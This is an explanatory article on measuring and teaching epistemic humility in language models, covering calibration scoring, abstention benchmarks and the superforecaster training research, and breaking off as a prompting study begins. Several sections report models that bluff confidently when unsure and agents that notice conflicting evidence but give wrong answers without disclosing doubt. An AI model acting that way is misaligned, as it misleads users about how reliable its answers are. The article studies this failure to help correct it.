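# Superforecaster Training Methods as a Template for Teaching AI Systems Epistemic Humility

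## What is epistemic humility, and how is it measured?

Epistemic humility is the habit of stating no more confidence than the evidence supports, admitting ignorance, and revising one's view when new evidence warrants it. Psychologists call much the same trait in people "intellectual humility". It has become a practical concern for developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these systems write fluently and confidently even when their facts are wrong.

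One proposed remedy comes from forecasting. During the 2010s, the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, found that some volunteers predicted world events much better than others and that a short course could improve people's forecasts. The project called roughly its top 2 percent "superforecasters". They tended to start from how often similar events happen, revise in small steps as news came in, track their accuracy, and review the forecasts they got wrong. Researchers have since built these habits into language models' instructions, their training rewards, and the larger systems around them. Judging whether that works requires a way to measure humility, which is harder than it sounds.

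### Three things to test

We can observe humility in people or models only indirectly, by checking whether their stated confidence matches their accuracy, whether they admit when they don't know, and whether they change their answers when the evidence goes against them. The first check has the oldest and most exact test, which is to collect probabilities, wait for the outcomes, and compare the two.

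To measure whether a model admits ignorance, researchers ask it questions it should have no way of answering. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) uses 3,000 such questions about invented entities, events after the end of a model's training data, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. It sorts the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, unhedged correct answers and unhedged wrong answers. Its "restraint" score is the share of replies that abstain or hedge, and its "hallucination resistance" score is the share that are anything other than unhedged wrong answers. A composite of these two scores and a calibration score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models, even though the models almost always found a fact in a document when it was there. Because of a gap in the scoring, a model that declined every question would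 get full marks on both restraint and hallucination resistance, and an unhedged correct answer to an obscure question counts against restraint.

Revision is harder to test, because the tester has to know what the model believed beforehand. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, first asked each model a question without any documents. They then gave the same question to an agent (a model that can run searches and other tools over many steps) along with two passages that contradicted each other, and compared this with a version in which the passages agreed. Another model read the transcripts and judged whether the agent noticed the conflict, whether it did further work to resolve it, and whether it told the user about any remaining doubt when its final answer was wrong. Accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points in every configuration that took this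 test. GPT-5, running in an agent system called OpenHands, fell from 58.4% to 3.2%. Across the wider set of tasks, some of the more accurate configurations noticed a conflict but then gave a wrong final answer without mentioning it. These judgements are more subjective than a forecasting score, because human annotators agreed with one another on only 76% of the cases about noticing a conflict.

A model can have some parts of humility and lack others. Calibration did not reliably go together with restraint in the 14 models that Şenol and colleagues tested, although that sample is too small to settle the matter. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and argues that humility lies in how one speaks to others, so even perfect calibration would not amount to humility.

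### Calibration and resolution

Suppose Ann and Ben forecast ten events, and three of them happen. Ann gives each event a 30% probability. Ben gives 90% to the three that happen and 10% to the other seven.

Ann gave every event a 30% chance, and 30% of them happened, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben is not perfectly calibrated, because everything he rated at 90% happened and nothing he rated at 10% did, which means he was underconfident. But anyone who had to act on the forecasts would want Ben's, because he has resolution, which Ann lacks. Resolution is the ability to separate the events that happen from those that do not.

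The usual way to score the two is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Ann gets (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.21. Ben misses by 0.1 every time and gets 0.01.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three terms. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, so that *n<sub>k</sub>* forecasts share the value *p<sub>k</sub>*. Write *o<sub>k</sub>* for the fraction of that group that came true, and *o* for the fraction of all the questions that did. Then

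$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

"Reliability" is a confusing name, because the term measures miscalibration and a reliable forecaster has little of it. For Ann and Ben the terms come out like this:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
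|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (30% on everything) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben (90% or 10%) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so a Brier score means little until it is compared with the score from always predicting the base rate (how often such events happen). Nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on fair coin flips. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a test set of 965 news questions, in which 28.5% of the events came true. A forecaster who answered 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204 without any research.

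Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, recall a 1998 proof that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather does, without knowing anything about weather. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise. They also show that miscalibration can be corrected from a forecaster's track record by replacing each forecast with the frequency at which events happened on past occasions when the forecaster gave that same number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the reliability term. This correction would not help Ann, because she gave every question the same forecast.

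Ann knows nothing beyond the base rate and claims nothing beyond it, which is about as humble as a forecaster can be. Ben claims too little, which breaks calibration but not the rule against overclaiming. Low resolution is a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of modesty. It is still worth measuring because a model could otherwise earn a perfect calibration record by being uninformative.

### Why honesty is the best policy under a Brier score

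Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. The Brier score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, so the score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property "strictly proper". Some sensible-looking scores lack it. If the penalty is the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, someone who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%, which lowers her expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30.

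The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

A higher log score is better, and the maximum is zero. Ann averages −0.61 and Ben −0.11. In practice, the log score differs from the Brier score at the extremes. If an event fails to happen, moving the forecast from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the Brier score (0.980 against 0.998), but the log score drops from −4.6 to −6.9 and keeps falling without limit as the forecast approaches 100%.

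Papers on language models often report expected calibration error as well. Researchers sort forecasts into bins, commonly ten of equal width, find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the fraction that came true, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size. Ann scores a perfect 0 and Ben scores 0.10, because the measure leaves out resolution. The score also depends on how the bins are chosen. With all of Ben's forecasts in a single bin, the gap between his average forecast of 34% and the observed 30% would give him an error of only 0.04, even though his forecasts were the same.

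AUROC, a measure of ranking, often appears alongside these. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as how often a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Studies calculate Brier scores in different ways, so their scores may not be directly comparable. Brier's original formula sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so scores on a yes/no question range from 0 to 2. The human forecasting tournaments kept that scale, on which Ann's 0.21 becomes 0.42. The discrepancy grows with more than two options. Someone who guesses blindly among four answers and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average if the study counts only the probability of the chosen answer, and 0.75 if it sums over all four. Studies that use the score as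 a training reward usually flip its sign so that higher is better, as Turtel and colleagues do.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for an answer to each multiple-choice question and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means complete certainty and 25 means a random guess among four options. This works with any model, but the number may partly reflect how the model follows instructions rather than how uncertain it is.

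Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes as it writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as a measure of the model's confidence in that answer. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also cites work in which models trained on human ratings gave written confidence that was more reliable than their token probabilities.

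The remaining common method is to ask the model the same question several times and check how much the answers agree. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, incompatible answers suggest that the model has no stable belief behind any of them. This method takes more computation because each extra sample requires another run of the model. It can also miss errors, since a wrong belief can be stable and produce answers that agree.

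These methods can give different confidence estimates for the same answer. Sarfati and colleagues found that small classifiers reading a forecasting model's internal activations were much better calibrated than the model's written confidence. A model may therefore have better information about its own reliability than its written confidence reflects.

Developers can change what a model writes in three broad ways. Prompting changes the instructions the model receives but not the model itself. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on further examples, adjusting its internal weights so that it produces text more like them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

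### Why right-or-wrong grading breeds overconfidence

Reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable answer commonly gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer gets the same score whether the model was cautious or confident, and Sarfati and colleagues note that training this way can worsen calibration even while accuracy rises.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure of an answer expects 0.1 points from guessing and zero from writing "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the student is. Of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Developers use such scores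 to choose among models and training methods, which favors models that guess when unsure.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target *t* with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1−*t*) points. Someone whose chance of being right is *p* has an expected score of *p* − (1−*p*)*t*/(1−*t*) from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. With a target of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

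A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tried this on 4,326 short factual questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right under ordinary grading. Having it answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed lowered that to 61%, but raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52 under grading that subtracts a point for each error. The researchers also tested penalties of three and nine points per error, which they stated in the question itself. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all had negative scores under both penalties, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

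The proof covers only what a test-taker should do. It is plausible, but a further inference, that real models bluff because developers select for test scores. The 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, whose token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the initial training on text and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. But that stage of GPT-4's training relied on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. The best-known piece of evidence therefore fits an explanation based on raters' preferences at least as well as one based on test scores, though under both explanations expressing doubt is either unrewarded or penalized.

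Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated in its choice of text after initial training must make errors about arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. It correctly spreads its probability over many dates but then states one of them as fact, so the user doesn't see the uncertainty in the token probabilities.

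### How calibrated are leading models?

In July 2026 ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model went through the set three times. A selection:

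| | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as the volunteer but had twice the Brier score. It is one of five models that scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting confidence no higher than chance. Claude Opus 4.6, like Ben, was somewhat underconfident, and this held on all four kinds of question. The human result deserves little weight because it comes from one person with internet access and a minute per question. The other results suggest that the best models of early 2026 could state sensible probabilities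 about short questions with a fixed set of options.

That competence did not extend to research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each. After they removed problems already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. That is a remarkable mathematical result, but the forecasts were badly overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by answering 50% every time.

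The paper groups the forecasts into five bands, and applying Murphy's formula to those bands gives roughly 0.267 for reliability, 0.010 for resolution and 0.093 for uncertainty. The poor score is therefore mostly due to miscalibration. The forecasts still ranked the problems somewhat usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model succeeded on 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Dividing every forecast by six would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.09, but finding that number in advance would have required a track record on similar problems. Part of the gap between forecasts and results also comes from the study's design, because the model picked its own problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher, which favours problems it had overrated.

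## What did superforecaster training teach people, and how well did it work?

Forecasting tournaments give people the track record that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra lacked when it rated its own chances on open conjectures. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran four of them between 2011 and 2015. More than 20,000 people made over a million forecasts, according to the lecture slides *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, 2023). Five university research groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, had the best forecasts in each of the first two years. Its experiments on its volunteers are the main evidence that a short course can improve people's forecasts of world events.

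### Questions, scores and random assignment

Each year the forecasters chose among 100 to 150 questions that intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and a forecast stood until the forecaster changed it. The project scored the standing forecast on every day the question was open and averaged the results, so anyone who ignored decisive news scored worse each day. On the tournaments' 0-to-2 Brier scale, a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Since people could skip questions, the researchers compared each score with the average on the same question.

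*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. In year 1 the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, which combined three training conditions (none, "scenario" or "probability") with three ways of working: alone, alone but able to see how others' forecasts were distributed, or in teams of up to 25. The project paid everyone who met the participation requirement the same amount, $150 in year 1, regardless of accuracy, and used leader boards to create competition.

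### What the course taught

The first training modules took about 45 minutes. Scenario training resembled what intelligence analysts already learned: imagine best and worst cases, question assumptions, look for the causes that could drive events. Probability training went by the acronym CHAMP, for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. The project merged the two modules in year 2. In year 3, after watching its best forecasters, it revised the list and added some political science. The result was CHAMPS KNOW, which still took less than an hour:

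| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes: start from how often similar events happen |
| H | Hunt for the information that matters |
| A | Adjust the forecast when evidence arrives, by as much as the evidence deserves |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models can help, within their limits |
| P | Post-mortems: review past forecasts |
| S | Select questions where you have an edge (in year 4, decide how much effort each question deserves) |
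| K | Know who holds power and what they want |
| N | Norms and procedures constrain institutions |
| O | Other political perspectives should inform the forecast |
| W | Wildcards, such as accidents, can upset any forecast |

The modules also explained the difference between calibration and resolution and recommended averaging estimates from separate sources, such as polls and expert panels. They warned against overconfidence, neglecting base rates, and noticing only evidence that fits one's view. Short quizzes tested trainees' understanding.

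*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the advice on base rates with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US intelligence agencies had stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons at the time, about 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and in the Middle East the figure was about 17%. These base rates are only starting points. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and a reference class of countries with that history would have given a higher figure. But an analyst who starts at 17% has to say what evidence justifies moving to near certainty, and Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered base rates.

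One question from year 1 shows how base rates and updating work together. Forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes occurred in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as "yes". Trained teams averaged a very poor score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The project needed many questions because good practice can lead to a worse score on any single one.

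### How much the training helped

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained people who worked alone, counting only those who had forecast on more than 30 questions in the year:

| | Untrained: score (people) | Trained: score (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| Year 1, scenario training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
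| Year 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, though its figure for year 2 is slightly higher. Each year's difference was statistically significant. That is a good result for an hour of training, especially as the benefit lasted through tournaments of eight months or more.

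Mellers and colleagues describe good calibration as "appropriate humility" and good resolution as "appropriate decisiveness". Training improved both in each of the first two years, and the statistical evidence was much stronger for resolution. Trained forecasters were still overconfident, though less so than untrained ones. Calibration was worst among forecasts of 100%. Those made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute these errors to forecasters failing to update, but people who were certain months ahead and wrong 30% of the time were also overconfident when they made their forecasts.

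People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, but having taken part in a previous year did not by itself improve accuracy significantly. Trained people updated their forecasts more often, most visibly in year 3, when they averaged 4.3 forecasts per question against 1.9 for untrained people. Using a statistical analysis, Chang and colleagues attributed part of the training effect to these extra forecasts in years 1 and 3, but not in years 2 and 4. Nobody was randomly assigned to update often, so motivation could explain some of the link between updating and accuracy. Mellers and colleagues found that the training effect remained after they controlled for the number and timing of forecasts.

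Ability, measured by a composite of three tests (numeracy, abstract pattern puzzles, and problems with a tempting wrong answer), also predicted accuracy every year. Training helped people at different levels of ability by similar amounts, apart from a small interaction between training and ability in year 1. The evidence on open-mindedness is mixed. A questionnaire on "actively open-minded thinking", which measures something close to epistemic humility, did not reliably predict accuracy in Chang and colleagues' data, but Mellers and colleagues report that better forecasters were more open-minded. Training, ability, updating and the personality measures together explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in people's scores.

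### Which advice went with accuracy?

In year 4, the trained forecasters submitted 6,714 written explanations and could tick a box to show which CHAMPS KNOW principles lay behind each one. Forecasts that cited comparison classes had the best average score, 0.17 (lower is better), followed by those that cited models or the selection of questions, at 0.26 each. Control-group forecasts with explanations averaged 0.49. Neither citing "adjust and update" nor citing the political principles as a group had a detectable association with accuracy. Forecasts that cited post-mortems did far worse, at 1.04, probably because people hold post-mortems after things have gone wrong.

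This is the most direct evidence for starting from base rates, but it is only a correlation. People who think of comparison classes may be better forecasters for other reasons, and the analysis treated every explanation as independent even though one person could write many. Trained forecasters who ticked no box averaged 0.37, better than the 0.42 for those who ticked at least one, so the boxes are a poor guide to what the training did. Chang and colleagues caution against concluding that the other principles played no role.

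### Teams and superforecasters

Working in teams helped more than training did. In year 1, people who could see the distribution of others' forecasts were more accurate than people who worked alone, and team members were more accurate still. Members who commented more tended to score better. The teams also received advice on giving constructive criticism and keeping standards of evidence high, so the experiment measured the combined effect of teamwork and that advice.

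At the end of year 1 the project took the 60 best performers, five from each of its twelve experimental groups (three of which traded in prediction markets), called them superforecasters and put them into five teams of twelve. Mellers and colleagues give the following average scores for year 2, by when in a question's life people made their forecasts:

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
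|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained individuals | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Untrained teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Trained teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were slightly more accurate in the first week a question was open than untrained individuals were in the last week. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members.

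### Bias, information and noise

To explain why these methods worked, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) split forecasting error into three parts in *Bias, Information, Noise*, using a coin as an example. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and you must give the probability of two heads. If you know nothing else, you should say 25%, for an expected Brier score of 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale. If you learn the first toss, that *information* lets you say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, which improves your expected score to 0.125. If you wrongly think the coin lands heads 60% of the time, you will say 36%, which shows *bias* because it is too high on average. If you mistake an unrelated toss for the first one, you will again say 0% or 50%. Your average forecast will still be a correct 25%, but the variation is *noise* because it is unrelated to the outcome, and your expected score worsens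 to 0.25.

The formal model supposes that an event happens when a hidden quantity *Z\** is above zero, and that a forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, *Z*. Then

$$\text{bias} = E[Z] - E[Z^*]$$
$$\text{information} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$
$$\text{noise} = \mathrm{Var}(Z) - \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

The researchers can estimate these from forecasts only by assuming that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise. Someone who knew that her reading was noisy would discount it and stay closer to the base rate. So noise in this model includes overconfidence, which is a failure of humility. For example, when the person misled by the irrelevant toss says 0%, two heads still come up a quarter of the time.

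Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made 30 days before each yes/no question closed. Because the three parts interact, they averaged each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could change. The figures below show improvements as a percentage of the comparison group's expected Brier score.

| | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
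|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 89% |
| Training teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 82% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 59% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 45% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 | 51% |

The project had designed the training to correct biases such as neglect of base rates. In this model, "bias" means overestimating or underestimating how often the status quo changes, and trained and untrained individuals overestimated change by almost the same amount. Training instead made forecasts less erratic. Satopää and colleagues suggest that trainees learned to distinguish probabilities that sound alike (95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 90% only 9 to 1), and that starting from base rates steadied their forecasts even where it did not correct them on average. They acknowledge that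 these explanations are guesses made after the fact, and that the noise term could include systematic errors the model leaves out, though the model performed well on simulated data.

In the same data, the status quo changed in about 19% of the questions, so forecasting a 19% chance of change every time would have scored about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. Untrained individuals scored 0.21 and trained individuals 0.19. Trained teams did slightly better than the constant forecast, at 0.14, and superforecasters did much better, at 0.08. The comparison is unfair to the forecasters because nobody knew the 19% in advance. Still, after an hour of instruction that put base rates first, the average person working alone did worse than someone would have done by giving the correct base rate every time.

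In roughly the last ten days before a question closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams, apparently because they rounded small probabilities down to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the leader board encouraged this. The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs only if they care about the score itself rather than their rank. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will usually score slightly better and occasionally much worse, which hurts her expected score but may improve her chance of finishing first.

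### Was it really the training?

Because participants were randomly assigned to the training, its effect can't be explained by better forecasters choosing to take the course. But the volunteers weren't typical. Every participant in the first two years had a bachelor's degree, nearly two thirds had some postgraduate education, 83% were men, and all had completed about two hours of tests to get in. Chang and colleagues reply that this group was more varied and better motivated than the undergraduates in most such studies. The course might do less for people who would never volunteer to make forecasts.

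The cut-off at 30 questions is more of a problem. The nine groups of year 1 averaged 177 people, but the cut-off left Chang and colleagues with 152 untrained forecasters, 119 with probability training and 113 with scenario training. If the groups started at similar sizes, the cut-off excluded more of the trained people, and those who remained may have been keener. Chang and colleagues defend the cut-off on the grounds that people below it earned no payment, were not invited back and probably did not take the task seriously. Mellers and colleagues provide a better answer, because their year 1 analysis covers nearly everyone assigned and they still found a clear benefit from training.

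The four yearly results are also not fully independent, because many people returned and stayed in the same group. Among new recruits alone, training improved scores by 10% in year 2, 3% in year 3 and 7% in year 4, and none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The groups were small, so this doesn't show that the training failed, but the evidence that it worked depends heavily on year 1 and on people who came back.

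The experiments also did not isolate the effect of any single piece of advice. The control group received no course, so part of the gain might come from feeling trained. Extra effort is an unlikely explanation, at least in year 4, when the control group reported spending slightly more hours a week on the task. A more serious problem is that scenario training did as well as probability training in Chang and colleagues' year 1 comparison, although Mellers and colleagues, with many more people, found probability training somewhat better. Perhaps much of the benefit came from what the two modules shared, such as the warnings about bias. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the project built the course "to win" a tournament, and they recommend testing the principles one at a time.

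The data mostly support selection as the explanation for superforecasters' results. Satopää and colleagues point out that superforecasters "earned their positions" and had no control group. The top 60 came in equal numbers from every group in year 1, so 20 of them had received no training. In year 2 they had talented teammates, a flattering title and a great deal of enthusiasm, all at once. Mellers and colleagues stress that their scores did not fall back towards the average, as they would have if luck had put them at the top. But they joined their new teams at the same time, which could have hidden some decline. Skill seems to have been involved, but it seems unsafe to assume that the course can produce a superforecaster's results.

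### Does calibration carry over to other subjects?

In a classic experiment that predates the tournaments, *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. The participants improved a great deal, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. This is some reason to doubt Chang and colleagues' suggestion that longer training would have produced larger gains.

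Between three months and a year later, some of the trainees took another test, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report in *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?* They answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people, and were still better calibrated than untrained people. But when the questions got easier, their confidence rose only about 30% as much as their accuracy, which was no better than the untrained group's 37%. The trainees averaged 67% correct on this test, as they had at the end of their training, so they may only have learned how confident to be on questions of that difficulty. The study also tested eight calibration experts, including the two researchers, and all eight were underconfident. They knew that people are usually overconfident and had overcorrected.

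*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) found much the same in professionals. It tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. In one task, the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and much better after it. In the other task, they answered true-or-false questions about which city was larger and rated their confidence. They were underconfident before the course and even more so after it. People who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other, even though both drew on the same knowledge. The study had no untrained comparison group, but both results fit a general drift towards lower confidence rather than a real gain in self-knowledge. The course focused far more on overconfidence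 than on underconfidence.

Changing the subject can also limit transfer, even when the task stays the same. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) asked 25 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates to answer general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 80% sure of, and gave them feedback. The share of ranges that contained the right answer rose from 42% to 59%. On petroleum engineering questions it was about 50%, no better than in a control group of 29. That was still above the trained group's initial 42%, so the researchers conclude only that any transfer was well short of complete. The trial was small, and two people had been moved to the control group after failing a quiz on the feedback.

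Evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football. Less than 30 minutes of generic training modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores, although the study was exploratory and relied on statistical matching to compare students. The Good Judgment Project's general advice also helped forecasters on subjects as different as bond yields, Ebola and Arctic sea ice. In both tournaments, though, people practised one kind of task for months, with clear questions, numerical answers and regular scores. Those scores don't measure whether the forecasters also became better calibrated at work or in everyday arguments.

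## Does telling a model to use base rates and think like a superforecaster help?

The easiest way to give a language model a superforecaster's habits is to describe them in its prompt, for example by adding a sentence about base rates. This requires no retraining. In the experiments so far, such instructions have done little to improve accuracy, and some that sound sensible have made forecasts clearly worse. Models have done better when they could look up the relevant numbers and calculate with them.

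### Anchoring on a base rate, step by step

One 2024 question on Polymarket, a website for betting on world events, was whether four launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket would reach space that year. Suppose a forecaster considers the question on July 1 and reads "four" as "at least four". Two launches have already reached space, on March 14 and June 6, so at least two more must do so in the next six months.

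She begins by looking for comparable cases to count. Starship's own record is the obvious place to start. The rocket failed to reach space on its first flight, on April 20, 2023, but its next three flights all got there. That makes three in 14.4 months, a pace that would bring 1.25 more in six months. If launches come at random around a steady pace, and she expects *λ* of them, the chance of two or more is

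$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

With *λ* at 1.25 this is 36%. The pace in 2024 alone was faster, at two in six months, and gives 59%.

She could also look at other very large rockets. The Saturn V flew from 1967 to 1973 and the Falcon Heavy first flew in 2018, which makes 13 calendar years by the end of 2023. Only two of those years, 1969 and 2023, had four or more launches. But Starship had already flown twice by the end of June. The other rockets did that in only three of the 13 years, and two of those three years ended with at least four launches.

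| Reference class | Count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V and Falcon Heavy, all years | 2 of 13 | 15% |
| Starship since its first flight | 3 in 14.4 months | 36% |
| Starship in 2024 | 2 in 6 months | 59% |
| Saturn V and Falcon Heavy, years with two launches by June | 2 of 3 | 67% |

She drops the 15% because it doesn't account for Starship already being halfway there. Each of the other three figures has a weakness. The 67% is based on three cases, the 59% is based on two flights, and the 36% includes a slow first year. None is clearly best, so she averages them and gets 54%.

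Last, she adjusts for the details of the case. The gaps between Starship's flights have shrunk from 212 days to 117 and then 84, and two more gaps of 84 days would fit into the year. But US regulators have to license the flights, which could cause delays. She settles on 60%. Starship flew again on October 13 and November 19 and reached space both times, so her Brier score is 0.16. Someone who had stopped at 15% would have scored 0.72.

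Honest counting in the example produced anything from 15% to 67%, so the advice to "start from the base rate" doesn't settle which number to start from. It is only useful to a forecaster who can find past cases and judge which of them resemble the one at hand.

### Thirty-eight prompts

The Starship question was one of 100 that Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put to four language models in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. The team included Tetlock and Mellers of the Good Judgment Project. The yes/no questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and their answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all without search tools.

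A control prompt simply asked for a probability. Each of the other 37 prompts added or changed one idea. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and compared each prompt with the control on the same question and model. A selection of the results:

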